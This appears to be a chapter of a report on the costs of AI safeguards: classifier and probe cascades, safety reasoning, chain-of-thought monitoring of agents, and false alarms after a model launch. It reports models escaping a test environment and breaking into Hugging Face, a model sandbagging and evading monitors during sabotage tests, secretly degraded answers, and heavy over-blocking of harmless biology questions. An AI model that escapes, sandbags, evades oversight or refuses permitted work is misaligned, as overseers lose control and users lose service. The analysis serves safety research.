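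Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that the retrained layer adds 4.25% to the guarded model's computing, and that the probes that need no additional text add 0.1%. Both numbers are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, but they show why the method that uses the least computing can be the best first stage in a cascade even when it is less accurate. Suppose that the second stage is a classifier as large as the guarded model and that the whole system may add at most 5%. With the probe as the first stage, the system can escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts to the classifier. With the retrained layer, it can escalate only 0.75%. The researchers found that the probe was the best first stage when the limit on added computing was below 5%, while the retrained layer generally did better when more was available. Either one reduced the computing needed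 for the full-sized classifier more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

A serious limitation of these results is that nobody had tried to attack the probes or the retrained layer directly. The test prompts included successful attacks from earlier red-teaming, but those attackers were trying to defeat other safeguards. If an attacker can reliably fool a weak first stage, their prompts never reach the second, so a cascade that does well on a fixed set of attacks could do much worse against people who adapt to it. The red-teaming of the later production system addressed this concern directly.

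### Probes for Gemini and other measurements

In an independent comparison, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their chosen probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to run a language model as the classifier, with broadly comparable accuracy. On their combined measure of error, which weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, the probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%.

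How well a probe works depends on its design. In one test, the researchers placed harmful requests inside long prompts filled with computer code. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. The chosen probe, which averages over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed 3%. Flash missed 6%. Training a different probe on long prompts also worked, but the activations no longer fitted in the processors' fast memory, which raised the one-off cost of training 22-fold. The chosen probe avoided that expense.

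A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash was also the model being protected, so if having a second copy check every prompt would roughly double the cost of the service, the cascade would add about 2%, similar to Anthropic's 1%. The exact saving is uncertain because, for the setting with the lowest error, Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, the cascade would cost about a twelfth or a thirty-third as much as Flash. The error bars are also wide, and they overlap for most of the settings compared.

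*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found a smaller saving. Placing a probe before a language-model monitor gave the same performance as the monitor alone at a half to a third of the cost. The experiment always sent at least 10% of cases to the monitor, so the saving could not have exceeded tenfold. Both this saving and the fiftyfold saving at Google are relative to the cost of the safeguard, not the cost of running the guarded model.

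Some cheap text classifiers do not need the specialised processors that language models run on. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) estimates costs from the rental price of a cloud computer and the time each request takes. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of classifier, costs about $0.17 per million requests. A fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters costs roughly $14, or 80 times as much. If an unguarded request costs one cent, as in the previous section's example, a million requests cost $10,000, so the $14 classifier adds only 0.14%.

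Such low prices are of little use if the classifier fails on new attacks. The same study tested a cascade of two small models on jailbreaks like those in its training data, and then on unfamiliar ones. The cascade's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from about 0.91 out of 1 to between 0.48 and 0.57.

### Computing is not the same as delay

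A safeguard can use a lot of computing without delaying the response, so response times alone don't show how much computing it adds. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies safeguards for models that work on encrypted text, measured several safeguards on a system with two processors. None of them delayed the response, because each finished its check before the model finished writing its 200 tokens. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, took up about 140 gigabytes of memory on the second processor. The paper's own method shares hardware with the model and cuts the number of requests the system can handle at once from 16 to eight.

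A check that needs little computing can still cause a noticeable wait if it sits where the rest of the system has to pause for it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain that a small prompt classifier can run alongside the main model, so it need not delay the first token. A cascade delays only the few prompts it escalates. Once the answer has started, a separate classifier is at least one step behind the model because it cannot read a token before the model produces it. A probe can give its score while the model is still choosing the token.

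Prompt checks are generally fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production classifier that answers with a single token, allow or block. The median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine out of ten finished within about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude network delay, and the test limited each text to 4,096 tokens. The average Claude.ai prompt in the sample from Sharma and colleagues was almost five times that length.

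Averages can hide the slowest cases. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) measured a simple classifier with a median delay of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but for one request in a hundred the delay was 326 milliseconds or more. A service that handles a million requests a day would have 10,000 delays at least that long.

A safeguard that checks an answer as it is being written has to keep up with the model it guards. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter safeguard that runs alongside the model and takes 3.7 milliseconds per decision. That is about 38% of the time an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write one token, and about 4% of the time a 70-billion-parameter model needs, so the safeguard keeps up easily with both. As with computing, the same safeguard is a smaller burden on a larger model.

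If the model has to wait for a check at each token, the delay adds up over a long answer. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports a delay of about 2.3 milliseconds per token on a model with 8 billion parameters, regardless of prompt length. That adds about 2.4 seconds to an answer of 1,024 tokens. The user would see slightly slower text rather than a pause, but software that needs the complete answer before continuing would wait an extra 2.4 seconds at every step.

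All these checks are fast because they produce only a score or a single token. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first is slower. The reasoning classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tried in 2025 wrote about 230 to 250 tokens before each verdict.

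## What do safety reasoning and the monitoring of agents add?

A safeguard that writes out its reasoning before it decides needs more computing than one that returns a single score. OpenAI's published figures for such safeguards are close to 20%, while a well-designed cascade of probes and classifiers can add about 1%. The extra tokens can come from a separate model that checks content against a policy, from the protected model's own thinking about whether to comply, or from monitors that follow an agent through a task. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

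### A separate model that reads the policy

OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model earned a reward when its judgment of content under a written policy matched that of human experts. It takes any policy as part of its input, so OpenAI can change the rules by editing a document, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining.

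This flexibility is most useful around a launch, when OpenAI knows least about how people will use a new model. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and a relatively large amount of computing for the Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, the Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block an unsafe video before Sora 2 finishes generating it.

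In October 2025 OpenAI released an open version of its Safety Reasoner, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model judged content under several policies at once and scored a point only if it got every policy right. The Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open model 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model, 43.2%. These scores look low because the test is strict. If it had used ten policies and the mistakes were independent, a model that was right about 94% of the time on each policy would have scored about 52%.

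Specialised training mattered more than size in this test. The two ordinary gpt-oss models, from which OpenAI built the safeguard versions, scored about 32%, so the training added 12 to 14 points. The larger safeguard model scored less than three points higher than the smaller one. An operator could therefore save computing by choosing the smaller model and lose little accuracy.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. For a developer with that much data, a classifier may therefore be more accurate as well as needing less computing. The case for reasoning is stronger when a danger is new, the policy is subtle or examples are scarce.

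The computing needed for one review depends on how much the reviewer reads as well as how much it writes. The average Claude.ai exchange in the previous section had a prompt of 19,323 tokens and an answer of 607. Suppose a reviewer the same size as the guarded model reads the whole exchange and writes 240 tokens of reasoning, about as many as Anthropic's experimental reasoning classifiers wrote. If writing a token takes five times as much computing as reading one, the review takes about 95% as much computing as producing the answer. The reasoning accounts for only about 6% of the review's computing, and reading accounts for the rest.

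With a prompt of only 100 tokens, the same review would cost 61% as much as the answer, and most of that would be for the reasoning. The reviewer also has to read the policy. A 2,000-token policy would add another 64% of the answer's cost, unless the system caches it by storing the computation from the first reading and reusing it. A conventional classifier doesn't have to read the policy because training has put the rules into its weights.

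For biology and self-harm, OpenAI limits the number of these reviews by placing a small classifier before the Safety Reasoner. OpenAI tunes the classifier to miss as little relevant content as possible, so it also passes on a lot of harmless material. The number of reviews therefore depends mainly on how many people discuss these topics, and much less on how many intend harm. Running some reviews in the background shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

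### What the 16% includes

In some launches, OpenAI has devoted 16% of total computing to safety reasoning, which adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else. This overhead grows faster than the share, and devoting half of total computing to safety reasoning would add 100%.

The 16% is the top of a range from launches, when OpenAI tends to use more computing on safety reasoning. The long-run average is probably lower. OpenAI does not name the launches or define total computing, so it is unclear whether the 16% came from a chatbot or from something like Sora 2, whose output needs repeated checks.

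The overhead is the share of answers reviewed multiplied by the computing a review takes relative to an answer. A 19% overhead could mean that OpenAI reviewed 19% of answers and each review took as much computing as an answer, or that its filter passed on 76% of answers and each review took a quarter as much. In the first case, a more selective filter would be the obvious way to save computing. OpenAI gives neither the share of answers reviewed nor the computing per review.

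### Reasoning inside the protected model

A model can also do some of this reasoning itself. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, its method of training reasoning models on its safety policies. Given the toxicology student's question, such a model might note that the subject is a chemical weapon, that the question is about treatment, and that the answer would not help anyone make the weapon.

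OpenAI credits the method with a significant improvement over earlier safety training. The method needs no second model to reread the conversation and no policy text in the prompt, so its only recurring cost is the extra tokens the model writes. But the rules are harder to change because the model learned them in training.

OpenAI's account of the method does not include a count of those tokens, which would be difficult to isolate because a sentence about whether an antidote question is safe may also help the model plan its answer. Researchers could measure the cost by giving the same requests to two versions of a model, one trained this way and one not, and comparing the average length of their reasoning. The requests would have to resemble ordinary traffic, since a set of suspicious ones would exaggerate the cost.

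If the model writes 200 extra tokens about safety on one request in 50 and 10 extra tokens on each of the others, the average is 13.8 extra tokens per request, or about 2% of a 607-token answer. When the model refuses a request, it can even write fewer tokens than it would have in a full answer. For example, 200 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token refusal add up to 250 tokens, less than half the length of that answer.

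Extra reasoning does not guarantee a safe answer. *Safety Context Injection* describes an apparent gap between thinking and output, in which a model seems cautious in its reasoning but still produces unsafe text. To close this gap, the paper tests two versions of the separate defender described earlier, which attaches a safety report to the request. In the lighter version, a guard model reads the request once and produces a short label. In the heavier version, an agent calls tools that analyze the request's intent until it has enough evidence for a judgment.

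The heavier version suits defence against attacks that hide a harmful aim in a long or innocent-looking text, but the paper warns against using such compute-intensive analysis on every request. Either version requires extra computing for the defender to produce the report and for the protected model to read it.

### Watching an agent's reasoning

A monitor uses the chain of thought differently, as evidence of what the model is doing and why. This works only if the reasoning contains such evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It introduces 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments.

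In what OpenAI calls intervention tests, the researchers change something about the task, such as by adding a hint about the answer, and check whether the monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot easily tell whether the agent solved the problem or used the hint. Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the agent took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor uses the agent's reasoning or actions to predict something the researchers can measure in the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated to earn its reward.

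OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean². In its basic form, it multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they reasoned for longer themselves, and each extra unit of computing improved detection more if they could read the agent's chain of thought. Monitoring was weaker in some cases, and monitorability was very low on a test of reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them.

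Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, took a simpler approach at Google DeepMind. They had a language model grade chains of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The reasoning of several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The method measures how readable a model's reasoning is by default, and the researchers recommend separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

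Chance can also distort measurements of monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found this flaw in OpenAI's own intervention tests. For each problem, the researchers ran the agent 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept the problem if the behaviour appeared more often with the intervention. But even if the intervention has no effect, the behaviour will appear more often with it about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for failing to explain an effect that does not exist.

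The correction uses 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether the effect is convincingly above zero, and the other 12 to score the monitor. This changed the interpretation of a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Monitorability had appeared to fall late in one training run, but the apparent fall came from noise. Under the new rule, too few problems showed a real effect from about step 600 onward to give a reliable score. In an earlier study, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability in two large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

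### The monitorability tax

A developer can make an agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Larger models do more computation for each token, so they can work out more in their activations without writing it down. A smaller model that reaches the same result has to do more of its reasoning in text.

OpenAI tested a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing that differed by up to a factor of about 100. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they scored equally on science, mathematics and programming tests. A smaller model at high effort could match the scores of a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more inference computing. OpenAI calls that extra computing a monitorability tax.

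By the rule of about two operations per parameter for each token, the tax is

tax = (P₁ × N₁) / (P₂ × N₂) − 1

Here P₁ and N₁ are the smaller model's parameters and the number of tokens it writes, and P₂ and N₂ are the same for the larger model. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The smaller model uses 1.6 times as much computing, so the tax is 60%. If it needed only 5,000 tokens, there would be no tax.

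This formula leaves out the monitor, which now has eight times as much reasoning to read. A monitor with 10 billion parameters would use 10% as much computing as the larger model to read 1,000 tokens, and 80% as much to read 8,000. With the monitor included, the more readable arrangement uses about 2.2 times as much computing as the original one. The user may also wait longer, since the smaller model writes each token faster but must write many more. OpenAI's study did not consider this delay.

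OpenAI also uses the phrase for a loss of capability. If the developer in the example used the extra 60% on the larger model instead, that model could write 1,600 tokens and might score slightly higher than the smaller one. Choosing the smaller model gives up that difference. This sense of the phrase is close to Leike's performance tax, except that it compares the model with an unmonitorable alternative instead of an unaligned one.

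OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small, but its text does not give a percentage for either version of the tax. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model did not fit the trend. The capability tests covered subjects close to those in training, so the tax could differ for unfamiliar work.

A developer can sometimes question the agent after a task instead of paying this tax on every task. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", with the original reasoning still in context, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought as well. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned very little. Giving the monitor only the follow-up answers, without the new reasoning, helped less. The results are preliminary, but the method is attractive because it uses extra computing only on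 cases that need a closer look. If a follow-up costs a tenth as much as a task and the developer asks about one task in 100, the added cost is 0.1%.

### Why long tasks cost more to watch

Agents can work for hundreds of steps, and a harmful plan may be visible only across many of them. Downloading a file, changing a permission and opening a network connection can each look normal, so a monitor may need to read the whole record to recognise an attack.

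Suppose that a task has 100 steps of equal length, and that the monitor rereads everything from the beginning after each step. It reads one step's worth of text, then two, then three, and so on up to 100:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 = 5,050

The monitor reads 50.5 times as much text as it would if it read the finished 100-step record once. For a task of n steps, the factor is (n + 1) / 2, so the total reading roughly quadruples when the task doubles in length.

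If an agent takes 100 equal steps and reading the whole record once costs 10% as much as the agent's own work, rereading the record after every step costs 505%. Caching avoids most of this cost. A monitor that stores its computation for the first 50 steps needs to process only the new text at step 51, although this processing still involves the stored tokens, and storing them takes memory. The monitor must also write 100 verdicts instead of one, so it remains expensive if it reasons at length before each verdict.

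Checking less often also saves computing, but it delays warnings. A monitor that rereads the record after every tenth step reads 5.5 times as much as a single pass, but an agent could take up to ten harmful steps before the next check. A monitor could instead read only the most recent steps, but it can then miss a plan that the agent has spread over the whole task.

A cascade reduces the cost without fixed gaps between checks. Suppose a probe watches every step at almost no cost and flags 2% of them, and each flag sends the full record so far to a larger monitor. If the flags fall evenly over a 100-step task, the larger monitor reads an average of 101 steps' worth of text, about the same as reading everything once. Longer tasks require more reading relative to a single pass, and at 200 steps the same flag rate means reading about twice as much.

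### What OpenAI monitors and what it costs

OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents well before Astra. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of records of agent activity over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal testing, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 records, or about seven a day, so human review was probably a small part of the cost. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

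The monitoring did not cover all of OpenAI's work with tools. In July 2026, models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The failure was therefore partly due to a gap in coverage, and extending monitoring to more workloads means paying to monitor each of them.

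OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities and extended the requirement to all of Astra's inference with tools.

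Classifiers read the model's activations on every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These use progressively more computing to examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff on three teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

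OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If the activation classifiers use as little computing as the probes in the previous section, the investigators must account for nearly all of the 20%. Anthropic's production classifier system also starts with a probe but adds only about 1%. OpenAI's investigators may review a larger share of the traffic, and they examine whole tasks, while Anthropic's second stage judges a single exchange.

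OpenAI measures the 20% against the monitored work alone, so it is comparable with the 19% for safety reasoning rather than the 16%. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, because the Safety Reasoner checks content against policies while the monitoring system looks for unauthorised behaviour by agents. If both ran at those rates on the same traffic and shared no computation, they would together add about 39%.

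How much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total bill depends on the share of inference it covers. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of half of all inference, the overall increase would be 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose that share. It also quotes a spokesperson as saying that the cost reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers.

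The estimate therefore covers training and testing, so it is not strictly safeguard overhead, which counts only safeguards on deployed models. OpenAI describes its monitoring of customers' use of Astra as parallel to the internal system but gives no cost figure. The 20% is a reasonable first guess for customers' use too, but the actual figure could be higher or lower. Customers mostly give agents ordinary work, which might trigger fewer investigations than hacking tests do. Their tasks may also be longer or need a quicker response.

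Besides adding monitoring, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems, and it reports that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August while engineers moved them to safer environments. The 20% figure includes none of these costs or delays. Anthropic faced the same pressures but, according to The Next Web, pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its existing safeguards were good enough for it to continue without a pause.

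### When reasoning becomes harder to read

The same spending on monitors buys less protection if the agent's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

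These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do under pressure, not how it normally behaves. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Better alignment would produce that result, but less revealing reasoning could also contribute to it, and the number of flags alone cannot distinguish the two. A lower monitoring cost is ambiguous for the same reason, since the cost falls both when the agent does less that needs investigating and when it gets better at hiding suspicious reasoning.

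Letting Astra reason for longer may not make it as easy to monitor as Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol. This means that, at most lengths, a monitor can learn less from Astra's record than from one of the same length from Sol. To restore the earlier level of detection, OpenAI might need more capable monitors, more follow-up questions or a more readable model, all of which use computing.

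Developers also have a financial reason to adopt designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses a more efficient design called a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes a token. Fortune (2026) reports that the design alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read the reasoning at all, but they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a company that kept its model's reasoning readable could pay more for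 every answer than a competitor that did not.

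## What do false alarms cost the people who use the model?

Safeguards add computing costs, and they also block some harmless requests. The rate of these false alarms depends largely on where the developer sets the classifier's threshold. How much a false alarm harms the user depends on what the user gets instead of the answer.

### Setting the threshold

The classifier scores some harmless requests higher than some harmful ones, so it will make mistakes wherever the developer puts the threshold. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and that scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack could describe their work in much the same words.

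Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker gains little by making a harmful request look slightly more innocent. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

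In a post about the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers aim to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission to find the weaknesses. Anthropic expects to block this too, until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
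- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
- Benign use, such as debugging or analysing logs. The classifiers are not supposed to block this, but sometimes do.

The categories affect what counts as a mistake. A penetration tester with the client's permission is making a harmless request, so the tester would consider a block a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's successor, uses the term only for blocks on uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which excludes the tester's case. Under that definition, a developer could report fewer false positives while blocking the tester as often as before.

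### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. That 0.05% rate is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system for weapons-related misuse refused.

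true flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one flag in 54 is correct. If 1,000 of the requests were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would produce 950 true flags and still about 5,000 false ones, so nearly one flag in six would be correct. A developer therefore cannot tell from the proportion of flags that are false alone whether the classifier is bad or attacks are rare.

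Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, raising the catch rate to 99% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The classifier then catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or 11,250 for each extra catch. If a block costs the user a dollar on average, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if each extra catch prevents more than $11,250 of expected harm. If a block costs $100, each extra catch has to prevent more than $1.1 million.

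Those amounts are small compared with the damage from a biological weapon, which is essentially Anthropic's argument for blocking so much. But nobody knows how much expected harm is prevented by blocking one harmful request. Most such requests would not lead to a disaster even if the model answered them, and a blocked attacker may try again or use another model.

### Requests and sessions

Developers may report the share of requests that a safeguard flags or the share of sessions with at least one flag, and the two can be very different. If each request independently has a probability p of triggering the classifier, the formula used earlier for repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests:

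1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.05%, the chance of at least one flag is about 0.5% in a session of 10 requests, 4.9% in a session of 100, and 39% for an agent that makes 1,000 calls. Someone who asks a few short questions a day might never notice a safeguard that regularly interrupts someone who runs agents.

A flag rate per session is hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes the average number of requests per session. If a safeguard flags 5% of sessions, the rate per request is about 0.5% when sessions average 10 requests, but about 0.05% when they average 100.

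Real flags are not independent, because a classifier that reads the whole conversation rereads any suspicious passage at every turn. Anthropic warns users who switch back to the stronger model after a fallback that the safeguards may trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation. When flags come in runs, they affect fewer sessions, but each affected session loses more answers. If the flagged 0.05% of requests always came in runs of ten, only about 0.5% of the 100-request sessions would contain a flag, but each of those would lose ten answers.

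### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved users. In April it had limited an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected security organisations because the model was good at hacking. Fable 5 was the first model of the class that anyone could use.

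Anthropic said in its launch announcement that classifiers would screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable model, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

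The 5% is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, and the announcement does not give the average length of a session.

Users complained about false alarms almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, though the model soon answered it normally. Osmani, a software developer, lost access to the stronger model while working on a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data. He thought the safeguards had a reasonable purpose but caught too much harmless material close to the dangerous requests.

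Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had a more serious problem. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, he reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he had typed only "hello!" A greeting is harmless, so the trigger may have been something else the model read, such as stored memory or standing instructions. The rate of less than 5% was irrelevant to Famulare because he could hardly use Fable 5 at all.

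The strongest reaction was to a hidden safeguard. On page 13 of the model's system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would subtly reduce the quality of answers to prompts that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models), without telling the user. Understanding AI thought Anthropic was probably worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academic researchers would not be able to test the model properly or use it for public-interest research.

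When a safeguard secretly lowers the quality of an answer, the user has no reason to reword the question or try another model, as they could after a visible refusal. Even people whom the safeguard never affects cannot rule out that a poor answer was intentional. A researcher comparing models could unknowingly publish a wrong result. On the evening after the launch, Anthropic dropped the plan and announced that it would openly send the affected requests to Opus 4.8.

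Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. It also quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who found that Fable 5 beat basically every other public model he had used by a considerable margin. Both could be right, because people working outside the restricted subjects mostly got the full model.

Users had Fable 5 for only three days at first. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

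### What independent testers measured

The share of requests that fell back depended heavily on what people asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects results from several independent organisations that tested the launch version. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an informal, unreviewed test by seconds0, whose identity is unknown.

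| Who measured | Material | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers' sessions | Less than 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| seconds0 (unreviewed) | 120 harmless exam questions | 36% of questions |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% of questions |

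These percentages depend on the mix of questions, so none of them is a general false-positive rate for Fable 5. The seconds0 test, for example, used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. They blocked 43 of the 60 on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, which is 72% of the questions in those subjects and 36% of the whole test. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same test.

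The classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology. The author concludes that they reacted more strongly to introductory teaching than to the more dangerous subject. This may be true, but 15 questions per subject are too few to establish it. If both subjects had the same underlying block rate, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The test does fit Anthropic's statement that most biology requests would fall back.

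Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% with the fallback to 55.56% without it, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The classifiers must have refused at least 38% of the questions, since each refusal can lose at most one correct answer. This loss barely shows in Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work and fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

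The safeguards also made testing harder. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

The classifiers, rather than the model's own training, caused almost all of these refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares how often several models refuse harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when no classifiers are running. Through the programming interface, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these prompts, while Opus 4.8, which replaced it whenever a classifier triggered, refused 0.35%.

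### Why an average hides the loss

False positives fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* warns that the figure of less than 5% is misleading for security teams, because they are not a representative sample of sessions. Suppose that biologists and security researchers account for 4% of sessions and that 95% of their sessions fall back, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then

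0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 4.8%

An average false alarm rate of 4.8% could mean that one group can barely use the model while another rarely notices the safeguards. It could also mean that everyone faces a 4.8% rate, which would be a mild nuisance. A developer would have to publish rates by profession or subject to distinguish the two cases.

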